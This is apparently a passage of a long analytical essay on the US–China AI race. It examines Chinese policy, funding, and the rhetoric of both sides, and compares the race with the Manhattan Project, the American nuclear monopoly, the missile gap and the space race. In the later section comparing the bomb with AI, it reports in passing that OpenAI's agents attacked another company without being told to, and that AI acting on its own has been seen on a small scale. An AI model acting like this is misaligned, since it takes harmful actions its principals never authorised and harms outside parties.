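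Money did help their ideas spread. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded the Center and RAND, and one of the officials, Tarun Chhabra, later joined Anthropic. Transformer discloses in the article that the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder. A reader who discounts the race story because of who funded it therefore has reason to discount Transformer's account a little too.

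The Biden administration used the story of a race with China to justify withholding chips, and Trump's advisers now use it to justify the opposite policy, selling American technology as widely as possible. One of those advisers, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change to American technology companies, which had made about as much money as they could under the controls and wanted customers abroad. Nvidia still says that America wins the race by "sharing our technologies with the world", while Anthropic says that it wins by keeping chips away from China.

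Both parties in Congress talk this way. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman, the witness, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the exchange to show how the race became an argument against regulating AI. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, went further and told his department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose aims don't quite match its users' aims. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote his order as an example of what the idea of a race can excuse.

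Invoking China doesn't always get a policy passed, though Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, even though lobbyists had argued that the ban was important for beating China. California's governor did veto the safety bill in the table, but the main reason he gave was that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. The record shows that many people found the story useful, but not how many laws or contracts would have turned out differently without it.

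A speaker with a stake in the matter may be right, but a company's warning is very weak evidence if the company would have given it anyway. Suppose a company would warn of a Chinese race 95% of the time if there were one, and 85% of the time if there were none. A listener who thought the chance of a race was 50% should raise it only to about 53% after hearing the warning. To learn more, the listener has to look at what China is doing.

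### DeepSeek in four accounts

The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 let researchers compare American and Chinese reactions to the same event. In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) summarize their study of how people discussed the release over the following months. They compared US government texts, articles on the website of China's state news agency Xinhua, and posts on two discussion sites, Reddit in the United States and Zhihu in China. Across all four sources, they tracked discussion of national control over chips, the scale of computing, and openness.

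The contrast was clearest over chips. DeepSeek had used Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had made less powerful so it could sell them in China under the export controls. A US House committee treated R1 as proof that the controls were being evaded. It accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around them and asked whether other chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhua treated R1 as proof that the controls had failed. In one article, it said the United States was trying to "strangle" Chinese industry and that DeepSeek had shattered the illusion that this could work.

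People online talked about other things. Reddit users discussed Nvidia's share price because the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value on January 27. Engineers on Zhihu celebrated the model but pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

R1 might also have weakened the case for enormous data centers, because DeepSeek had matched rivals with a small fraction of the computing power people thought was necessary. Neither government drew that conclusion, and American officials argued for more energy and faster construction.

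Liu and Widder see a loop in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, which then become evidence that the race is real. Their examples support this quite well, since each government fitted a surprising result into what it already believed. Their further claim, that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes", is harder to accept. The two official accounts differ on whether the chip controls work, but both describe the United States as trying to hold China back and China as trying to break free. Reliance on CUDA would be a problem for Chinese companies even if nobody had ever used the word "race". And a Reddit user's concern about Nvidia's shares doesn't show that the user rejects the idea of a race.

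Chinese institutions tell self-serving stories as well. Global Times' *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) appeared the day after Washington put 80 more companies on an export blacklist. ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* translates an editorial in the *Beijing Cultural Review* that contrasts American "runaway tech capital" with DeepSeek's "human-centered" path. According to UCHRI's *The Fiction of “Socialist AI”*, Chinese officials use such language to strengthen state control, and companies use it to make the pursuit of profit look more respectable. Chinese statements therefore warrant as much skepticism as American ones.

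### The evidence that China is not racing to superintelligence

The AI Plus plan of August 2025 mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, as Transformer notes. China's main economic planning agency compared AI in the *People's Daily* with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which suggests it sees AI more as a technology to spread through the economy than as a weapon to get first. Even the usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and can refer to a system useful in many industries.

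The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only in a promise to "explore development paths" for it. Prominent Chinese scientists disagree about what those paths are. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that real AGI would need a body to act in the physical world. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers were unconvinced that AGI was imminent.

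Official calls for cooperation and human control go back several years:

- In 2024 a resolution on reform, which Xi helped to draft, proposed a system for overseeing AI security.
- In February 2025 Chinese scientists and policy experts launched a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries, with government support.
- That July Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan that called for global solidarity to keep AI safe and controllable.
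- In July 2026 Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He strongly endorsed open source, according to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, and China announced cooperation with developing countries.
- In November 2026 he told Trump that AI must remain under human control.

These statements are easy to make and suit a country that is behind, so they are weak evidence for the same reason as OpenAI's warnings. They may not even refer to the risks that worry Americans. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the authorities often use it for political stability. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects Chinese discussions of AI risk, which count text inciting people to overthrow the socialist system among the dangers. When DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies signed a safety pledge in December 2024, some Western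 researchers thought that the two countries' views were converging. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, warns against that conclusion. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China offers a middle view in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. She argues that Beijing takes the risks seriously but refuses to regard its own progress as the problem.

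What China gave up or chose not to do is better evidence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explains in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules. Most of the testing that companies do still concerns political and social content. A government that believed in a decisive race to AGI would hardly have let its companies lose months over chatbots' political answers.

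China has also not gathered its scarce chips into one national project, which Transformer calls a necessary condition for a serious state-led attempt at AGI. And Beijing lets companies publish their best models. The columnist in DT Next's *Risk and reward* likens America's attitude toward AI to how countries treat nuclear weapons, and China's to how they treat nuclear energy, as something to sell and share with friends. He once suspected that China favored openness only because it was behind. He became somewhat more confident that it was sincere in July 2026, when Beijing let Moonshot AI prepare to openly release Kimi K3, a model close to the American frontier. His doubt is still reasonable, because Kimi K3 was slightly behind that frontier, and China's decision about a model that led the world would be better evidence.

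### The evidence that it is racing

The 2017 plan shows that China wanted to lead in AI before most Americans were talking about a race. In the translation that *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes, the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to "firmly seize the strategic initiative". By 2030, China was to have an AI industry worth about $150 billion and be the world's primary leader in the technology. The Chinese government was using the language of a race, but the plan does not make the first superintelligence its goal, and an industry can lead the world without building one.

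Chinese company leaders have been more explicit. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a step toward the final goal, artificial superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised 380 billion yuan, roughly $50 billion, for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The company sells cloud computing, so Wu has the same reason as an American executive to make big promises about AI's future to customers and investors. In July 2026 a co-founder of Zhipu told Elon Musk on X that China would match Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year.

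Transformer argues that the Chinese laboratories' investments are a fraction of Western ones, and compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. The comparison is a bit unfair because Zhipu is a start-up and Alibaba's budget is many times larger. American companies still spend far more in total, but the gap is better evidence of how fast Chinese companies can progress than of what their goals are.

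The state supplies money too. In 2024 China launched a new phase of its national chip fund, worth about $47.5 billion according to an opinion article from the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for the AI industry. Reuters reported that China also advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States for security reasons. These actions show that the government considers AI strategically important, but chips and loans can serve factories and hospitals as well as a superintelligence project.

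Military interest is equally ambiguous. Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* describes AI as a driver of what Beijing calls "comprehensive national power", which includes military modernization as well as surveillance, industry and science. The Chinese army's purchases of DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles fit that description, but an army can want better unmanned vehicles without expecting AI to make every other army obsolete.

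Washington now calls AI "superintelligence," so news since September 2026 of a US-China "superintelligence" dialogue is not evidence that Beijing shares Wu's goal.

Judging by the documents and spending, China very likely wants to lead the world in AI, and some of its largest companies likely want to build superintelligence. There is little sign that the Chinese government has made superintelligence a national objective. It could be running a secret program, but an attempt at the frontier needs tens of thousands of scarce chips, and diverting that many from commercial companies would be hard to hide.

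Ó hÉigeartaigh says that there is a race to AGI, but that American companies are running it against each other. His comparison is slightly lopsided because it compares American companies mostly with the Chinese government. The American government has no Manhattan Project for AGI either, although a commission asked for one, and neither government is visibly racing to build superintelligence itself. Both countries have companies that say they want to build it, and the American ones have far more computing power.

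His argument is also stronger against some versions of the race than others. Biden's officials feared that China would reach AGI first and dominate, but there is little evidence that Beijing was trying to do so. David Sacks wants the world to run on American chips and models, and China is certainly competing for that market. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, one participant, Edelman, says that Americans overuse the idea of a race because it is simple, but that people on both sides "absolutely see this as a race".

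### How a false story could come true

Rendall and colleagues warned that the American story could push China into a race it is not yet running. Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. American investment meant as protection looks to China like preparation for an attack, and China's response then looks like proof that the Americans were right. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make its rival feel less safe. The essays in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) make a similar case. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarizes it as the claim that whether the race is real matters less than the choices people stop considering once they believe in it.

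The chip industry is the best-documented example. American controls created a "sense of urgency" in China, according to Harvard's Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia. Chinese suppliers' share of the country's AI chip market rose from less than 10% before 2022 to almost 50% three years later. DeepSeek has since optimized its V4 model for Huawei's chips.

The market share exaggerates the effect of the controls. Suppose Chinese companies sold 10 of every 100 AI chips in China and foreign companies sold 90. If foreign sales then fell to 10, the Chinese share would reach 50% without any increase in production. Chinese production has grown, but China wanted its own chips well before the controls. The 2017 plan had already named the lack of high-end chips as a weakness. Without the controls, Beijing would probably have followed the same policy, but more slowly and with more Nvidia chips in use.

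The story of a race also affects people who build AI. In September 2026, the day after Amodei published his call for a slowdown, a DeepSeek researcher named Liu Shengyu wrote a blog post that spread widely in China. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates it. Liu expected AI to match his skill at writing software for chips within a year or so. He kept working because other companies would build the technology even if he stopped, and said he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". He especially didn't want Anthropic to control AGI, an outcome he compared to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

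That is close to Aschenbrenner's argument with the countries reversed. Each man thinks the other side would misuse a monopoly and concludes that his own side must keep building. Liu is one engineer, and the pressure he describes comes more from rival companies than from governments. But readers on Chinese technology sites overwhelmingly agreed with him, and a state-owned business outlet covered his post sympathetically. They are among the Chinese people best placed to work with American safety researchers, and the ChinaTalk article reports that they are starting to see American companies as motivated only by hostility to China.

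Chinese supporters of safety rules may also lose arguments at home. At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, a Chinese participant complained to Samm Sacks and others that the newly released American Action Plan made it very hard to argue for guardrails in China, because its opening line described a race for "global dominance". Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns of a more dangerous reaction, in which a cornered China looks for leverage over the United States in places such as the Taiwan Strait.

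So far, American provocation seems to have changed China's chip policy and its engineers' mood more than its national goals. After the congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project in November 2024, Beijing published AI Plus and a Five-Year Plan that promises to explore AGI. It might have announced its own Manhattan Project if the commission's call had been enough to start a race. This is mildly reassuring, although the next provocation might be an actual American project.

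### Catching up without declaring a race

China could end up with superintelligence soon after the United States even if its government never set out to build it. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but Arbel and Tokson point out that the release still gave competitors a valuable clue by showing that the approach could succeed. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that faster American progress speeds up China's. Someone who fears China can instead conclude from the same episode that a country with good engineers can stay close to the frontier without a national plan for AGI.

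Beijing's goals could also change faster than its plans suggest. Singer and Sheehan (2025) explain in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese AI policy has swung between growth and control since 2017, depending on how strong the leadership thought China's technology and economy were. A Chinese model as capable as Mythos might therefore lead to stricter control, or persuade leaders that AGI was within reach and worth a national effort. Aschenbrenner feared that the Party would "wake up" to AGI in the future, without claiming that it already had.

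How likely that is depends partly on why China has held back. The Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank that argues for strict export controls, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have named the shortage of advanced chips as the main limit on their ambitions. If they are right, China's apparent restraint is largely forced, and selling it more chips would bring it closer to a race. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, gives a less worrying explanation. She says that spreading AI through industry suits China's strengths, including a strong manufacturing base, plenty of industry-specific data and many mid-level engineers. On her account, more chips would mean more AI in factories and hospitals.

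Both explanations could be true of different people. Wu would probably use additional chips to train larger models, since he has said where he wants those models to lead, while planning officials would want the chips for industry. When chips become less scarce, who gets them will be better evidence of China's aims than speeches about cooperation. If most of them go to a few laboratories for enormous training runs, with the government's help, Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim will be much harder to defend.

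## What the Manhattan Project and other races showed

Aschenbrenner wrote in "The free world must prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The commission that asked Congress for an AGI program in 2024 modeled its proposal on the Manhattan Project. Dan Wang drew the opposite lesson from the loss of the American nuclear monopoly. The comparison is so common that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, has a separate category for studies of the years between the discovery of fission and the first attempts to control it.

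### A race against a program that had stopped

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin unexpectedly split the uranium nucleus by bombarding uranium with slow neutrons. The New York Review of Books cites their discovery as one good reason Allied scientists had to worry that Germany was ahead. Germany also had the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and from 1940 it controlled a Norwegian factory that made heavy water, a material useful in reactors. Many people believed Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

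The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard helped persuade Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, but the large American effort, the Manhattan Project, began only in 1942. At its peak it employed about 130,000 people, most of whom built or ran its factories. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl's *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) puts the project's share of American GDP in 1944 at 0.4%.

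By then Germany had decided against a similar effort. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists working on a bomb thought it would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. German scientists continued their research but never turned it into a large industrial program, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

The Allies did not know this. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a team called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The Germans were just as badly informed. Bernstein and Cassidy describe how German physicists held in England believed they were far ahead until they heard about Hiroshima. The physicists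 then made up a story that they had chosen not to build a bomb because they did not want Hitler to win.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos to help deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled a "disagreeable shock" in March 1944, when Groves said at dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In a quotation in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he explained that he stayed because he couldn't be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. Once he learned that they had abandoned their bomb project long before, he resigned and left before Christmas. He was the only scientist to leave for moral reasons, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*.

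Some of the others stayed because the war with Japan continued and the bomb was close to working, while some did not reconsider. Richard Feynman later said that he had joined because of the German threat and never thought about that reason again after Germany's defeat. In July 1945 Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving it a clear chance to surrender, but the petition never reached him.

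Belfield and Ruhl call the fear of a German bomb mistaken, but say the scientists were right, given what they knew, to push for an American one in 1942. The German estimate of three to four years from June 1942 supports them, since it would have put a German bomb between mid-1945 and mid-1946, and the first American test took place in July 1945. Germany would probably have taken longer, because it was short of money, materials and safe places to build. It did not try to build a bomb, but nobody in Washington could have known that it wouldn't.

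The danger from Germany is much harder to use as a justification for the work after November 1944. By then the project had momentum and uses that did not depend on the German threat. Belfield and Ruhl add that without the American sprint, the Soviet Union could not have stolen American secrets and built a bomb so quickly. The project therefore shortened the time before the United States faced a hostile nuclear power.

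### Four years of monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet test of August 29, 1949. For most of that time it had very few. The table gives the government's declassified figures, though some historians' counts for the later years are higher.

| Year | American bombs | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Soviet troops occupy most of Eastern Europe |
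| 1946 | 9 | The Baruch Plan fails at the United Nations |
| 1947 | 13 | Polish Communists rig an election |
| 1948 | 50 | Communists seize power in Czechoslovakia; the Soviet Union blockades West Berlin |
| 1949 | 170 | The blockade ends; the Soviet Union tests a bomb; Communists win the Chinese civil war |
| 1950 | 299 | North Korea invades the South |

Even these figures overstate American strength, because the Air Force could not have used the early bombs quickly. It stored them in pieces, and a team of several dozen men needed about two days to assemble one. In 1948 it had only around 30 bombers that could carry them.

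James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped that the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with. At a conference in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded nothing important. Byrnes came home complaining that the Russians did not scare. Over the next three years, Stalin imposed Communist governments across Eastern Europe. He did withdraw his troops from northern Iran in 1946. Truman later claimed that he had forced the withdrawal with an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

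When Stalin cut the roads and railways into West Berlin in June 1948, Truman sent B-29s to Britain. The Air Force had not modified them to carry atomic bombs, though newspapers described them as atomic bombers. The city survived because American and British aircraft flew in more than two million tons of supplies over about 15 months. Stalin gave up the blockade in May 1949, when the United States was still the only country with atomic bombs.

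The bomb may have helped by making Stalin unwilling to shoot down the aircraft. It may also have discouraged an attack on Western Europe, though historians have little evidence that he planned one. It's generally easier to deter a rival from taking something than to force him to give up what he already holds. Stalin's army was already in Warsaw and Budapest, and he could reasonably doubt that Truman would start a nuclear war to remove it.

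Spies helped end the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. It still had to find uranium, build a reactor and train engineers, and even without spies it would probably have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952. In July 1949, less than two months before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

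### Whether the United States could have imposed a settlement

The US nuclear monopoly would be a counterexample to Aschenbrenner's theory if the United States had a decisive strategic advantage and gained little from it, but much weaker evidence if the country never had such an advantage. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or been in a position to get one. He suggests it could have used that advantage by building bombs as fast as possible and threatening to destroy the industry behind any foreign nuclear program.

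The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, thought the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of them. John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped create game theory, favored attacking before the Soviet arsenal could grow. Both reasoned that if war was coming, it would be far less destructive while only one side had the bomb.

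Military planners were less sure that an attack would work. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon reported on the existing plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It expected the bombing to kill as many as 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million, and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. But it did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and it thought Soviet troops could still advance into Western Europe. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home after 1945.

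Preventive war also faced moral and political objections. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned his remarks, and Truman told the public the next month that Americans did not believe in preventive war. In 1953 President Eisenhower still asked his secretary of state whether their duty to future generations might require them to start a war at the best available moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war the following year.

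The United States therefore held back partly because it could not have imposed a settlement without intolerable losses and partly because its leaders did not want to. These reasons are hard to separate because the arsenal became large only as the monopoly was ending. If the country had made bombs its first priority in 1945, it might have had hundreds by 1948, and Truman would have had a more realistic choice about whether to impose a settlement. The episode is good evidence that a brief lead in a terrible weapon need not bring domination. It is weaker evidence about a weapon that could disarm a rival with few deaths, as Aschenbrenner imagines, because the prospect of killing millions of civilians was one of the main things that stopped Truman.

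### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States also offered to give up the bomb, on conditions. In March 1946 Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a public electricity agency, released a report proposing an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear facilities. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of the proposal to the United Nations in June. Baruch added that no Security Council member should be able to veto punishing a country that cheated.

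The two sides disagreed about who should go first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the inspections and controls were working. The Soviet counterproposal, made five days later, would have banned and destroyed all bombs first and settled most inspection questions afterward. Either sequence required one side to trust the other during the transition. Stalin also expected the Soviet Union and its allies to lose most votes in any international body. He had ordered an all-out bomb program the previous August and probably would not have stopped it for any plan Truman could have offered. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

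Governments once seriously discussed giving an international body a monopoly over the atomic bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the bomb and a sense of crisis led people to consider proposals that would normally look naive or extreme. A frightening AI incident could have the same effect. Some writers already want an international monopoly over advanced AI research, modeled on the Baruch Plan. Rendall and colleagues warn that such plans face some of the obstacles that have always prevented international control of atomic energy.

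A rival may not believe a promise to share the benefits later. In 1986 Ronald Reagan told the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that the United States would share its planned missile defense. Gorbachev did not believe him and said, as Bostrom retells it, that the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. Beijing, facing tighter chip controls, could doubt Amodei's call for cooperation for the same reason.

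### The missile gap and the race to the Moon

In the late 1950s many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. Intelligence analysts estimated in 1958 that it could have 500 by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign. Then American spy satellites began to photograph Soviet territory. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, wrote that the 1961 estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about 40 American missiles. The declassified estimate from September of that year gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, which would still have left the United States ahead.

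The buildup continued after the truth about the missile gap was known, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles alone. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article argues that the sprint hastened the present situation, in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. It also notes that the army and navy had doubted the gap but their dissent made little difference. The air force, which would operate the missiles, made the higher estimates.

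Belfield and Ruhl take these two cases as a warning about talk of an "AI gap" with China, though they do not say that all arms races are imaginary. They advise investing heavily in intelligence about what a rival can do and wants to do, and then assessing it calmly. In 2022 they also reassured readers that the United States and its allies dominated chips, research and talent. That reassurance is weaker now because Chinese models have come much closer to American ones.

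The objection also relies on two cases in which fear of a rival's progress was mistaken. That fear was justified in the case of the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 a panel of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised Truman not to hurry to build one, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would also hold back. The Soviet Union was already working on its own. Andrei Sakharov, the leading designer of the Soviet bomb and later a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have persuaded Stalin to stop and that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for foolishness. Someone who studied only this case would conclude that assuming a rival has made no progress is dangerous.

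The space race was real as well. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 and put the first person in space in April 1961. Kennedy then chose the Moon because it was a distant enough goal for the United States to catch up, and two Americans landed there in July 1969. Soviet leaders had secretly ordered their own landing program in 1964, but their giant rocket failed in all four of its test flights. Afterward, Soviet officials denied that they had been racing, and many people in the West believed them until 1989. Beijing's silence about a race to superintelligence is therefore weak evidence that China is not racing. Soviet secrecy had limits, though, since American satellites photographed the rocket on its launch pad.

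The White House compared AI with the space race, but the race to the Moon is weak support for the claim of generational stakes. It had an unusually clear finish line, and winning brought the United States great prestige and some useful technology, but no lasting power over the Soviet Union. The last astronauts left the Moon in 1972. Satellites have mattered far more to armies and economies, and the United States was second to launch one.

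### Britain's long lead

Britain in the Industrial Revolution is the best example of a technological lead that shaped the world for generations. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain produced about 2% of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and 20% in 1860. China's share fell from about 33% to 20% over the same period, and to 6% by 1900. (Estimates for the eighteenth century are rough.)

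Britain's industrial lead also gave it military power. In the First Opium War, from 1839 to 1842, a British force that included armed steamships defeated China, an empire of about 400 million people, on its own coasts and rivers. Britain made China open five ports to trade and give up Hong Kong, which China got back only in 1997. Chinese leaders still date their country's "century of humiliation" from that war. Someone who thinks AI will be a second industrial revolution can fairly argue that falling behind in the first one harmed China for more than a century.

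But Britain's advantage built up over several decades before it could do this, as Ding's theory of diffusion would predict. It let Britain dominate only countries that had barely begun to industrialize, and never France or the United States, which were close enough behind to copy its methods and defend themselves. China's position in 2026 is much more like France's in 1840 than like its own at that time.

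Britain also tried export controls. Skilled workers could not legally emigrate until 1824, and Parliament kept some restrictions on exporting machinery until 1843. These controls did not keep the technology in Britain for long. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run a cotton mill in Derbyshire, left for America in 1789 and soon built working machines in Rhode Island from memory. By 1900 the United States manufactured more than Britain. British rules and habits, the use of English and the London financial markets all outlasted Britain's lead, so a country can lose a technological lead and keep some of what it gained.

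### How long leads have lasted

Bostrom collected dates for six technologies that the superpowers considered important in the twentieth century. His estimates of how long the second country lagged behind the first are approximate.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
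| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| ICBM | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

(The Soviet Union tested a partly fusion-powered bomb in 1953 and a full one in 1955. The lag of 36 months uses the later date.)

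The second country lagged the first by about 26 months on average, but no case was near that figure. Three lags were four months or less, and three were between three and five years. The short lags occurred when both countries had been working toward the same goal for years. Followers often had help from spies and published research, and they knew it could be done, so they did not have to wonder whether to try.

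Earlier leads could last much longer. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years. Ideas that need no factory can also stay secret for a while, which may be more relevant to AI. British government cryptographers secretly knew two central ideas of modern encryption in the early 1970s, but academics found them independently and published them in 1976 and 1978.

Bostrom compares these lags with the time AI might take to go from human level to far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, even a four-month lead would let the leader finish before the follower began, but if it takes decades, both countries would be developing such systems together despite a five-year lead. The history of technology therefore gives a reasonable range for the lead, from a month to five years, but we can't tell from it whether a lead of that length would be enough.

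The lags also measure only the time to a first success. The Soviet Union had a handful of bombs in 1950, when the United States had about 300, so its four-year lag in testing a bomb became a much longer lag in building an arsenal. But a larger arsenal did not let the United States dictate terms. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, it had more than seven times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, and Kennedy still secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, because even a few Soviet warheads could have destroyed American cities.

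### The bomb and AI compared

James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, wants people to stop calling the AI competition an arms race. He writes that AI, unlike battleships or missiles, can be measured in so many ways that someone can pick figures to support almost any story. He considers AI a software tool, "not easily made lethal", and thinks a company's revenue and market share are the best measures of success. His point about measurement is good, but he is less convincing when he calls AI a tool, because OpenAI's agents have already attacked another company without being told to. The arms race comparison is still useful if one considers each difference separately.

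| Difference | Atomic bomb | AI | Effect on the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of success | An explosion that others can detect | Disputed tests, and models that companies can keep private | Raises the risk of a mistaken race |
| Control | One government project | Competing companies, with some state help | Lowers the chance of quick national domination |
| Civilian use | None for the bomb itself | The main use so far | Lowers the cost of coming second, but makes stopping harder |
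| Copying | Designs easy to steal, factories hard to build | Finished models easy to copy, chips hard to make | Lowers the value of being first |
| Self-improvement | None | AI already helps to build its successors | Raises the value of being first |
| Acting on its own | Impossible | Possible, and already seen on a small scale | Raises the danger to everyone |

An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet test five days after the explosion, and Truman announced the news within a month. His government's forecast had been wrong by years, but it soon learned of the error. Nobody has a similar way to detect a breakthrough inside an AI laboratory. The engineer Missy Cummings, quoted by Belfield and Ruhl, adds that a country can quite easily fake progress in AI, and its rivals may then spend heavily to match something that does not exist. A hidden lead is also a poor basis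 for threats, since a rival will not give way unless it believes the weapon exists.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, answered to the president, and after the war Congress gave the government a monopoly of atomic technology. The historian Niall Ferguson, writing for the Hoover Institution (2026), sees two barely controlled AI races, one between a few companies and one between the two superpowers. A government that wanted to dominate the world with AI would first have to take control of a company with customers, investors and foreign staff. This would slow the government down, though perhaps not by much in an emergency. But the race between companies would push them to move fast even if Washington and Beijing agreed to slow down.

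Because AI has civilian uses, coming second is easier to bear than it was in the race for the bomb. A country without the best AI model can rent it or use a slightly worse one, whereas a country without the bomb in 1950 got no benefit from anyone else's. The same civilian uses would make a Baruch Plan for AI much more intrusive. An international authority that owned the uranium mines would have affected ordinary people very little, but one that controlled every large data center would have power over banks, hospitals and offices.

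Fuchs could give Moscow the bomb's design but not the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the explosive material. A thief who copies a finished AI model gets the product and needs only enough chips to run it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research concluding that current security cannot stop a state from stealing a model. Easy copying lowers the stakes of the race by shortening the leader's advantage, but it doesn't make the world safer, because it also gives dangerous systems to more people.

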